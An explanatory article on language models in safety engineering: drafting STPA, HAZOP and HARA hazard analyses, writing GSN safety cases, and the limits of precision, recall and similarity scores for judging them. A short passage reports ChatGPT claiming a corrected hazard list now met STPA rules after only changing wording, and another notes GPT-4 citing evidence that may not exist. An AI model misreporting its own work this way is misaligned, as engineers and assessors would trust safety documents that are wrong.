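# Language models in safety engineering: generating safety evidence, writing safety-critical software, and checking the results

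## How safety is shown, and where language models come in

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill or injure people or cause serious damage. It runs the brakes of cars, the flight controls of aircraft and the shutdown systems of chemical plants and reactors. The companies that build it have to make the system safe enough and convince someone else (a regulator, a customer, an outside assessor) that they have done so. Convincing others produces a lot of text, including lists of hazards, requirements, test reports and arguments. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, engineers have begun to use large language models for some of that writing and some of the programming.

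A car's automatic emergency brake is a good example of how safety engineering works. It monitors the road ahead with radar or cameras, warns the driver when a collision is close, and brakes if the driver does nothing. The European Union has required one in newly registered cars since July 2024.

### One brake, from hazard to test

Work starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. Engineers have several methods for this, such as STPA, HAZOP and HARA. One obvious hazard is that the brake fails to act when something is in the way. Another is that it brakes hard for no reason and causes a rear-end collision.

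Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, the team then rates each hazard on three scales: how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters (exposure), and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). The team looks up the three ratings in a table in the standard to find the integrity level, which sets how rigorous the development must be. The team assigns that level to a safety goal, a top-level statement of what the system must do or avoid.

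Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, went through these steps for an emergency brake in a driving simulator. Their safety goal was for the brake to act when there are obstacles in front of the car. To imitate a failure, they switched the brake off without warning the simulated driver, who never brakes. They rated the hazard using the speed difference at impact and the time left before the collision. They used simulation because the usual procedure relies on brainstorming and the participants' experience, so two teams can rate the same device differently.

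The ratings can change the outcome a lot. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, worked through a case in which a driver leaves adaptive cruise control on while taking a tight exit ramp. The car may not slow enough and may hit the one ahead. Severity is rated at the top of the scale, but exposure is low and the standard's examples treat the situation as easy to control, so the result is "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. NHTSA doubted that anyone had shown drivers to be that reliable. It also noted that the standard grades each hazard by its worst driving situation, so the final grade could still be higher.

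Other industries have their own scales:

| Field | Standard | Levels, least to most demanding | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation software | DO-178C | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the consequences |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | QM, then ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| Industrial systems | IEC 61508 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far the safety function must reduce the risk |

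ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level and SIL for safety integrity level. The aviation and automotive letter grades run in opposite order, so level A is the strictest grade in an aircraft and ASIL A is the least strict in a car. The aviation scheme also leaves out probability. According to NHTSA, DO-178C reflects the view that the chance of a software error can't be quantified the way the chance of a part wearing out can.

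The team derives requirements from the safety goal. A Waterloo group that includes Fischmeister used STPA to do this for an emergency brake. Suppose one requirement, with invented numbers, is "When the time to collision falls below one second, the software shall demand full braking within 100 milliseconds." A programmer turns that into code, and a tester puts a dummy car on a track and measures the delay.

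Verification means checking that the product meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that those requirements were the right ones, which is often harder. A brake that was permanently on would satisfy Sini and Violante's safety goal. They deliberately left unintended braking out of their study, but a real project needs a second goal to cover it. NHTSA's comparison attributes most software-related accidents to flaws in the requirements, and a minority to code that departs from them.

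The team also records the links from each hazard to its requirements, and from there to the code, the tests and the results, a practice called traceability. If someone later changes the threshold from one second to 0.8 seconds, the links show which tests to rerun and which hazard to reconsider.

Finally, the standards call for the checker to be independent of the maker, and more so when a failure could do more harm. IEC 61508 goes from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation. Suppose the brake's programmer reads "obstacle" as "vehicle". Her code will ignore pedestrians, and if she also writes the tests, they will include only vehicles, so the code will pass. A second person who reads the requirement afresh might interpret it differently.

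### The safety case

All of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) quotes a definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". ISO 26262's definition, which appears in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), is narrower and requires an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from the development work satisfies them.

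The safety argument is the reasoning in a safety case, and the safety evidence is the analyses, test results, reviews and proofs that support it. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). In GSN, a goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution points to a piece of evidence. Context sets the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement deliberately left unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice.

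Written out as text, a small and simplified argument for the brake could look like this:

- Goal 1: The emergency brake is acceptably safe.
- Context 1, attached to Goal 1: Passenger cars on public roads, with a human driver.
- Strategy 1, supporting Goal 1: Argue over each hazard in the hazard analysis.
- Assumption 1, attached to Strategy 1: The hazard analysis contains all credible hazards.
- Goal 2, under Strategy 1: The software demands full braking within 100 milliseconds when the time to collision falls below one second.
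- Solution 1, supporting Goal 2: Track test report for the braking requirement.

A real case would have a goal for unintended braking next to Goal 2, and many more goals below. Under the notation's rules, a goal must be a statement that can be true or false, a solution must be a noun phrase, and no goal may support itself, even indirectly. But an argument can follow every rule and still be wrong. SCSC acknowledges that GSN "simply provides a means of documenting an asserted argument".

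Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For example, "The track was dry on all the test days" would be a defeater for Solution 1, and more testing could resolve it. Doubts about Assumption 1 are harder to deal with, because the whole argument depends on it and no amount of track testing can show that the team thought of everything.

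Keeping such a case up to date is also tedious. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as laborious to produce, prone to error and hard to keep consistent as the system changes. If the software changes and nobody repeats the checks, the evidence may no longer support the claims. These difficulties help explain why people want to automate the work.

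### Where language models come in

A language model is a large neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It computes a probability for each possible token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training shifts the probabilities towards answers that people rate highly or code that passes tests. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can, for instance, compile its code and revise it when the compiler reports an error.

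This process favours likely text, which is often but not always true. Text with a wrong unit in a requirement or a missing row in a hazard table will therefore be as fluent and well formatted as correct text. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, point out that the output can change from run to run and between model versions, which is a problem for an industry that wants a fixed, auditable path from requirement to product. Asking the model why it wrote something doesn't help much, because the answer is more text from the same process and need not match the computation that produced the first output.

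Even so, models now appear at every stage of the brake's path:

- Hazards: Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a run of studies since 2024 in which models drafted fault trees, tables of failure modes and HAZOP reports.
- Requirements and test plans: Fraunhofer's *Generative AI as a gap filler*, from the German research organisation, describes a prototype assistant that could identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them and help plan the verification and validation.
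- Code and tests: the ten senior experts whom Sun and Staron interviewed, at four companies that make embedded software (the kind that runs inside machines), described models writing code, unit tests and compliance documents. One said that a model "becomes much better" once it has access to the compiler. Another said that a developer cannot just take the code and has to rewrite it.
- The safety argument: *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) lists earlier work in which models wrote safety cases in GSN and searched existing ones for defeaters.

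Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, go through the whole engineering lifecycle and find language models attractive for almost all of it, though still prone to errors. They worry both about engineers who reject the models without good reason and about those who rely on them too much.

It is harder to say how many engineers work this way. In late 2025 RunSafe Security, a company that sells protection for embedded software, surveyed more than 200 people in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. More than 80% said they used AI for tasks such as coding, testing or documentation, and 83% had put AI-generated code into production, according to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*. Testing and validation was the most common use, ahead of writing code. RunSafe has an interest in the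 result, and code in critical infrastructure is not necessarily safety-critical. Still, the figures are high enough that the practice would be common even if they were greatly overstated. They offer little evidence about hazard analyses and safety arguments, though, and no survey seems to have counted the safety engineers who draft those with a model. O'Neil, Lock and colleagues (2025) have started to ask practitioners in the UK and US for their views, and report in *Preliminary Findings of Practitioner's Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes* that early adopters have met numerous obstacles.

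In another survey, of 450 automotive professionals, 71% were putting AI into their vehicles, according to the *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026) from Perforce, which sells development tools. Perforce's announcement (Perforce, 2026) said they were using AI in their product design, which is easy to misread as a count of engineers with AI assistants.

ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. If a neural network in the brake decides whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, its mistakes happen while the car is on the road. The Indian edition of the same report, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*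 (2024), warns that the behaviour of safety functions that use AI is hard to explain and their performance hard to guarantee. If a language model is instead used to write the code that compares the time to collision with one second, its role ends before the car is sold. The car then runs ordinary code, which people can read, test and perhaps verify with machine-checked proofs.

That makes the engineering tool the easier of the two to accept, provided that somebody checks its output. A human engineer's signature on a hazard analysis is some evidence of its quality, because she has training and a record, and an assessor can question her and hold her to her answers. A model's output comes with nothing equivalent. Since neither the model nor its stated reasons can serve as evidence, the question is what must be checked, by whom and against what.

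The brake's code can at least be checked against a written requirement, but there is much less to check the hazard list against. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers will draw five different, defensible fault trees for the same system, and that nobody can verify before a product is in use that an analysis has found every way the product could do harm. He contrasts this with programming, where code either compiles or doesn't and tests either pass or fail. The contrast is a bit too neat for safety-critical code. If no one thought of unintended braking, no requirement or test will cover it, and the code will pass its tests even if it can cause unintended braking.

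## Hazard analysis with ChatGPT and later models

Engineers have developed hazard analysis methods that make them less dependent on luck to think of hazards such as unintended braking. Most hazard analysis experiments with language models have used one of these methods, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed at MIT. It is based on the premise that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed, as well as from broken parts.

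### STPA on the emergency brake

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the four steps of STPA from the method's handbook. First, the team lists losses, such as an injury or a damaged car, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system, so "the car gets too close to what is ahead" (H1) and "the car slows sharply for no reason" (H2) are hazards, but "the radar fails" is not.

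Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. The emergency brake's software commands the brakes, and the radar, camera and speed sensors send information back to the software. The driver can also brake or accelerate.

In the third step the team takes each control action in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four ways, and here they are for the brake command:

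| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake command from the emergency brake software | An obstacle is ahead and the driver isn't braking (H1) | Nothing is ahead (H2) | The command comes too late for the car to stop in time (H1) | Braking ends while the obstacle is still ahead (H1) |

Each filled cell is an unsafe control action. Filling in the "provided" column leads the team to unintended braking, even if nobody had thought of it before. In the last step, the team looks for the causes of these actions, called loss scenarios. For instance, the radar might misidentify a metal sign as a stopped car.

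By Raeisdanaei and colleagues' count, a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, so people understandably want a language model to write them.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a workshop method from the process industries, in which operators, maintainers and engineers go through a plant one pipe at a time. They use guide words such as high flow, low flow, no flow and reverse flow to ask what could happen in each case, as a participant explains in Chemical Processing's *Can an AI Copilot Streamline HAZOPs?*

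HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment) is the ISO 26262 procedure for finding the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause in particular driving situations. It ends with the three ratings and the integrity level, as in the emergency brake example.

### Precision, recall and the missing list

Precision and recall measure how good a list of hazards is. Precision is the share of the list's entries that are real hazards, and recall is the share of the system's real hazards that the list contains. Suppose a system has 40 real hazards and a model lists 20 entries, 15 of which are real hazards. Its precision is 15/20, or 75%, and its recall is 15/40, or 37.5%.

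Experts can estimate precision by reading the model's list and crossing out what is wrong. Calculating recall requires a complete list of the real hazards, and anyone who had one wouldn't need the analysis. Researchers usually use a list that experts wrote earlier, so they measure recall relative to those experts. A hazard that both the experts and the model missed doesn't lower the model's recall, and a real hazard that only the model found may count as a mistake.

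Raeisdanaei and colleagues ran into this problem with examples from the STPA handbook. They asked a model which hazards could lead to which losses, for 75 pairs across five systems, and scored the answers against the handbook. The model recovered every link in the handbook, but for a radiation therapy machine, half of the links it proposed were scored as false because the handbook didn't list them. The researchers checked these and found that several were real links the handbook had left out, including the one between exposing a non-patient to radiation and injuring a non-patient. If the people who developed STPA can miss that link in a textbook example, an expert list for a whole car will have gaps too.

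A reviewer can spend some time deleting wrong entries, but a missing hazard leaves no trace in the document. Engineers can estimate how many hazards two analysts both missed from the overlap between their lists, but only if the analysts' omissions are reasonably independent.

### The first experiments

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) tested the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023. Diemert and Weber described three versions of a water heater to it, from a tank with one heater and one thermometer to a more complicated system with valves and a second feedback loop. They then asked 78 yes-or-no questions based on STPA's guide phrases, such as whether switching the heater on too early could push the outgoing water above 90 °C. Both were experienced with STPA, and they graded every word of the answers.

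Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. Errors often appeared alongside correct statements. When asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water, ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve has no effect on the temperature of the outgoing water. Opening the valve lets in cold water, which cools the tank.

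These figures measure only precision. Humans had written the questions, and the prompt stated that no dangerous events existed beyond those listed. When Diemert and Weber omitted that statement in preliminary runs, ChatGPT described other dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing. The statement made the answers easier to grade, but it also ruled out finding unlisted dangers, which is where a model would be most valuable.

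Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, did look at what ChatGPT would find. They started from two published expert analyses, one of an emergency brake and one of a system that adjusts electricity demand when supply is tight. They then compared three ways of dividing the work:

| Division of work | Unsafe control actions, against the experts' list | Skill needed | Time |
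|---|---|---|---|
| One request for the whole analysis | Missed some, added some | None | Low |
| One request per step, with the answers taken as they came | All of the experts', plus others | Little | Medium |
| One request per step, with experts revising each answer | All of the experts', plus the most others | Much | High |

The experts listed four unsafe control actions for the brake command, and the single request produced two of them. The missing two were braking for too long or too short a time, and braking when there is no risk of collision. STPA's form is supposed to reveal the latter, which is unintended braking.

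Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT with enough human involvement may outperform experts alone. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the result came from ChatGPT and how much from the experts. In the third arrangement the experts added their own knowledge at every step, and no group of experts spent the same extra time without ChatGPT. The result for the middle arrangement is also less clear than it appears in the table, because the researchers elsewhere rated its coverage of hazards as only partial.

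They also varied the wording of the prompts for 38 control actions in the electricity system. A prompt built on STPA's own template raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question. But it correctly identified, on average, 1.5 fewer unsafe control actions per request than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. A team that judged prompts by how few mistakes they produced would pick the template and find fewer of the real problems.

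John Thomas had a much worse experience in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (2024). He uploaded the STPA handbook, which he co-wrote, to ChatGPT and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a fault in the thermal control system, which the handbook doesn't accept as hazards. When he asked for corrections, it changed a few words and stated that the list now followed the rules. After 22 rounds and about two hours, he had two acceptable hazards, each one sentence long. He estimates that a person could do the same work in 10 to 20 minutes, after half an hour or less of learning the method. Thomas deliberately used plain prompts, so better ones might have helped. His main worry was that most of the wrong results would look reasonable to anyone without training in STPA.

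Other studies from these years reached similar conclusions. Siddique cites one in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out complete analyses unaided, using both STPA and FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which looks at how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally fuller than Gemini's. But both models failed at systems thinking and did not follow up on their answers to earlier prompts, which is a serious weakness in a method where each step builds on the one before.

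Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 86% for text similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. The safeguards they suggested were also heavily skewed towards procedures for staff to follow. A high similarity score can therefore be misleading, because it shows that a worksheet reads like the experts' worksheet, not that its scenarios are valid. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) similarly argues that comparing a model's output with human output isn't enough, because evaluators must also be able to detect errors that only models make.

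Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported the best figures of this period. They gave GPT-4o a picture of an aircraft wheel brake control structure and lists of losses and hazards, then asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios as correct and useful.

The second number is probably too high, though, because the annotators seem to have been lenient. The prompt's hazard list included several hazards from unrelated examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators judged all 22 useful for an analysis of aircraft wheel brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because STPA lets a scenario link directly to a hazard, but the satellite hazard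 is still irrelevant to an aircraft. They also acknowledge that the handbook's examples may have been in the model's training data.

### Newer models on industrial cases

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its benchmark contains 3,000 HARA cases from industrial car projects, with 1,000 held back as the test set. Certified functional safety engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops.

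In every case, the malfunction is that the car produces drive force nobody asked for. The model receives the driving situation, including the road, weather, speeds and other road users. It must describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate exposure, severity and controllability. Another language model graded the descriptions against the engineers' versions. On a sample of 180, its grades agreed closely with those of certified engineers.

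With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. They did far worse at describing the chain of events leading to the accident, where no model scored above 0.2 out of 1. Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts as plausible but lacking context. In one case, the engineers' answer described the car running downhill into a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model's described a straight urban road. The scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope, so some of the gap may come from the reference answers.

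The ratings were poor too. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the integrity level, at 0.261. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. GPT-5.5 picked the right level in 41.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules that use no language model, such as giving the top severity rating whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. These rules scored a macro-F1 of 0.171, better than five of the 18 model-prompt combinations.

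Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. The share of level A to C cases that they wrongly graded as QM, the grade below A, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

The model and the engineers disagreed most about controllability. In one case, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers judged this easy to control and assigned ASIL B, while the model judged it hard to control and assigned ASIL D. NHTSA questioned the controllability rating in its cruise control example, so the engineers' answers are also open to dispute. Still, a model that disagrees with them this often can't be left to set the ASIL by itself.

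SAFARI provides little evidence about recall, because every case gives the model the malfunction and the vehicle-level hazard. The models didn't have to identify hazards themselves, such as a car accelerating on its own.

Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium report tests of models on more open-ended work. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used multi-step prompts and worked examples to produce a HAZOP of a portable water production system. Experts on the system then reviewed the HAZOP's coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared models' hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. She found the models promising for documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but not as a replacement for expertise.

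### Second source of ideas or sole analyst

The main arguments for letting a model do the whole analysis are speed and cost. One of Lee and colleagues' HAZOP worksheets cost about a cent. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) wanted a faster HARA for autonomous vehicles so that safety work could keep up with rapid software development. They automated as much of it as they could but still concluded that expert review was crucial.

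Diemert and Weber note that the outcome of a human analysis depends on the analysts' experience, attentiveness and creativity, and a tired team can miss things that a model would list. But this is a better argument for adding a model than for removing the team. If the model is the only analyst, nobody catches what it misses, and none of these experiments gives reason to think that it misses little.

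A model with mediocre recall can still be useful as a second source of ideas. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which the engineers find 80 and the model finds 50. If the model is as likely to find a hazard that the engineers missed as any other, it will find 10 of the remaining 20, and the combined list will have 90. On the same assumption, if the engineers' recall is *h* and the model's is *m*, the combined recall is 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*).

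The formula assumes the two miss things independently, which is probably optimistic. Qi and colleagues expect models to help most with risks that are well known in general but that a particular team has overlooked. Risks new or specific to one product are less likely to be in the training data, and engineers also find them hardest. In their electricity study, ChatGPT did suggest some problems missing from the experts' list, such as a local controller raising demand while the central one is trying to cut it.

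Wrong suggestions can also help. Diemert and Weber found that checking ChatGPT's explanations made them think harder about the water heater and led them to ideas that weren't in the answers. However, both knew STPA well and read every word of the answers.

The arithmetic also assumes that the engineers still find their 80. If they read the model's list first, they may search less widely, partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Siddique therefore distinguishes several arrangements. In one, engineers review a list that the model has already written. In another, they and the model work separately and a lead analyst merges the results. In a third, the engineers finish their own analysis and then ask the model what is missing. He argues that the first is the riskiest and estimates that reviewers there spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking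 what the model wrote, leaving 30 to 40% for looking elsewhere. This is his own estimate, not a result from an experiment with safety engineers. Still, the advice is easy to follow, since asking the model second takes no more work than asking it first.

### What a structured workflow adds

A single prompt such as "list the hazards" tends to produce text that is inconsistent in structure and hard to trace back to its inputs. Fraunhofer IKS, one of the German organisation's institutes, has built tools that split the job up. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes three phases:

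1. The engineer writes a short description of the system. The tool turns it into a list of requirements, which the engineer corrects and approves.
2. The tool generates candidate hazards from the approved description, guided by categories from safety standards. The engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries and refines the rest.
3. The tool proposes ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and calculates a safety integrity level from them.

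The checkpoints matter because, as Qi and colleagues noticed, a mistake in an early step of STPA led to larger deviations later when nobody intervened. An engineer who corrects the system description in the first phase prevents this, and only has to read a page rather than a finished analysis.

The tool for hazard identification also uses retrieval-augmented generation, looking up relevant passages of safety knowledge and adding them to the prompt. According to Fraunhofer IKS's conference summary, a limited trial on a manufacturing task shared by people and machines found that this workflow produced hazard descriptions that were better and more clearly structured than those from an off-the-shelf model, and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop. It still found fewer hazards than experts did on their own. The workflow's structure therefore helped with precision and reviewing time,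 but recall remained the weak point.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses recall more directly. In its STPA tool, the model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary code then creates four empty slots for each control action, one for each way the action can be unsafe, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. For example, once the diagram includes a brake command, the model has to address unintended braking. Further checks flag vague words such as "adequate" and compare any standards the model cites with a reference list.

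They ran the tool with five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o listed 45. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a fourfold difference on the same systems means the slots don't make an analysis complete. The slots can only cover the control actions in the diagram.

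This limitation matters for the emergency brake. When Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the brake's control structure, the answer included sensors, a controller, an actuator and the vehicle, but no driver. Given that diagram, Tetteh and colleagues' code would generate all four questions about the brake command but none about a driver who presses the accelerator while the car is braking, unless an engineer noticed that the driver was missing and added one.

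## Safety arguments written by language models

Once a team has its hazards and test results, someone has to write the argument that connects them, which can be long for a large system. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of air traffic control, where a safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. The paper comes from a group at York University in Toronto (not the University of York in England, where GSN began) that has run a series of experiments in which language models write such arguments.

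### A quiz and two published cases

In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) started by testing GPT-4's knowledge of GSN with 19 questions derived from the GSN standard. Thirteen were about GSN's rules, such as whether one element can have several others beneath it, and six asked for small samples, such as a goal with two sub-goals. Two graduate students marked each answer from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate). The average over four rounds was 1.44, which the researchers translated into a grade of A. GPT-4 got some of the shapes wrong, putting assumptions in angled brackets and justifications in square ones, although GSN draws both as ellipses.

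They then asked GPT-4 to reproduce two published safety cases. One, with nine elements, was for an X-ray machine similar to an airport body scanner. Its top goal is that all causes of overradiation have been eliminated. Two goals support it, one for the software and one for a timer that cuts off the beam, each with two pieces of evidence. The other case, with 14 elements, was for a machine-learning component that uses the sound of a car's tyres to detect whether the road is dry.

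Every prompt named the system and the objective of the safety case. The researchers varied whether it also included domain knowledge and the rules of GSN. Four prompts, four runs and two systems gave them 32 generated cases. Three raters compared each with the original, again on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a program calculated the similarity of the texts:

| Published case | Resemblance, rated by people (1 best, 5 worst) | Reasonableness of added elements (1 best, 5 worst) | Text similarity (1 is identical) |
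|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre noise | 3.00 | 2.69 | 0.89 |
| X-ray machine | 3.38 | 2.31 | 0.87 |

A rating of 3 means "moderately correct". Domain knowledge and GSN rules together improved the resemblance for the tyre case from 3.5 to 2.5, but made no difference for the X-ray machine.

The ratings for added elements need careful interpretation. In one run, GPT-4 added a goal about compliance with all relevant safety standards and supported it with "Compliance certification documents" and "Training records and operation manuals". The researchers counted these as valid elements that a human author might have overlooked. But the prompt for that run contained no domain knowledge, so GPT-4 had no information about whether the manufacturer had any such documents. The suggestion is useful as a reminder to an engineer, but a finished safety case that included it would refer to evidence that might not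 exist.

### Filling in a pattern

Engineers often start from an argument pattern, a reusable argument with blanks. Odu and colleagues wrote such patterns as predicates, which are short statements in a fixed format that both people and programs can read. A pattern for the emergency brake could begin like this:

- Goal(G1, "{System} is acceptably safe")
- HasPlaceholder(G1)
- Strategy(S1, "Argue over each hazard")
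- SupportedBy(G1, [S1], 1)
- HasMultiplicity(S1, [G2], 1 of *)

The second line marks G1 as having a blank to fill in. The fourth puts the strategy under the goal, at level 1 of the diagram. The last line means that the strategy needs an unspecified number of goals like G2 beneath it.

The researchers selected five systems from 92 earlier studies. Each system had a published pattern and a published argument made from it. The researchers gave the models one system, a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease, as a worked example and tested them on the other four: ACAS Xu (collision avoidance for drones), BlueROV2 (an underwater vehicle), an infusion pump and an instant messaging server. The arguments for ACAS Xu and the messaging server are about security rather than safety.

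GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each filled in the patterns five times for each of eight prompts. A program compared the results with the published arguments using three measures. "Exact match" compares characters, BLEU compares short runs of words, and cosine similarity compares the texts as lists of numbers. With no pattern and no other help, the median scores never exceeded 0.05, 0.03 and 0.23. The prompt that most often came out best included the worked example, information about the system and the predicate rules. These are GPT-4o's results with it, along with ratings by two of the researchers:

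| System | Exact match | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Reasonableness, rated by people (1 best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Infusion pump | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Messaging server | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

GPT-4o got nearly the same scores for ACAS Xu when the prompt included the pattern and the rules but no worked example or information about the system. Exact match was 0.82, slightly higher than before, and cosine similarity was 0.85. Most of the similarity must therefore come from the fixed wording of the pattern. The researchers had also completed part of the reference themselves by simply replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu" in four elements. Information about the system mattered much more for the infusion pump, where cosine similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.27 when the prompt lacked both that information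 and the example.

The models had trouble when a pattern left the number of elements open. The published BlueROV2 argument has 24 elements, but in one comparison GPT-4o wrote 42 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 18. GPT-4 Turbo wrote only one copy of a goal that appears three times in the original. A similar mistake in the brake's argument could leave it with a goal for failure to brake but none for unintended braking. GPT-4o wrote all three copies and developed two that the original leaves unfinished, which made its argument less similar to the original but possibly more complete.

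### Baidu Apollo

The published arguments in these experiments may have been in the models' training data. Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, avoided this problem by writing a new argument for the trajectory prediction component of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. This component estimates where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go.

The researchers began with a hazard analysis, in which they listed five functions of the component and put the word "wrongly" in front of each, as in "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". This led to four safety goals, including preventing collisions with obstacles at intersections. They then followed three of the six stages of AMLAS, a published method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. After a review by two of the researchers, the resulting safety case had 38 elements.

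GPT-4o had to recreate the manually written safety case for the component. It received the AMLAS patterns as predicates, the DeepMind example, an explanation of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and documents from the manual work. Over five runs, it averaged 0.39 for exact match, 0.47 for BLEU and 0.82 for cosine similarity. With a prompt that only requested a safety case for the component, the averages were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.21.

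The researchers wanted to learn whether a model could outperform human experts, but they can't learn this from a comparison in which the human version gets a perfect score by definition. A model that wrote a better argument would lose points for every improvement.

The human version also has problems. It relies on a requirement that the average error in an obstacle's predicted position stay within 0.001 metres, but no one can predict a pedestrian's path to the nearest millimetre. The researchers also assumed that all obstacles move independently and that no one had detected erroneous behaviour in operation. Apollo's developers had not reviewed the safety case. A generated argument that repeated the one-millimetre requirement would look more like the human version than one that questioned it.

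Odu and colleagues suggest that a model can quickly produce safety arguments that take people months to write, but their experiment used GPT-4o only for the last step. People had already done most of the work: the hazard analysis, the requirements and the system descriptions. Without that material, GPT-4o's output had almost nothing in common with the arguments people had written.

### What a similarity score can show

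The simplest version of cosine similarity counts how often each word occurs in two texts. This gives two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and the similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The sentences "The brake acts when an obstacle is ahead" and "The brake acts when no obstacle is ahead" each have eight different words, and they share seven. Their similarity is 7 / (√8 × √8), or 0.875, even though the first describes a working brake and the second describes one that causes rear-end collisions. GPT-4 scored about the same for the X-ray machine.

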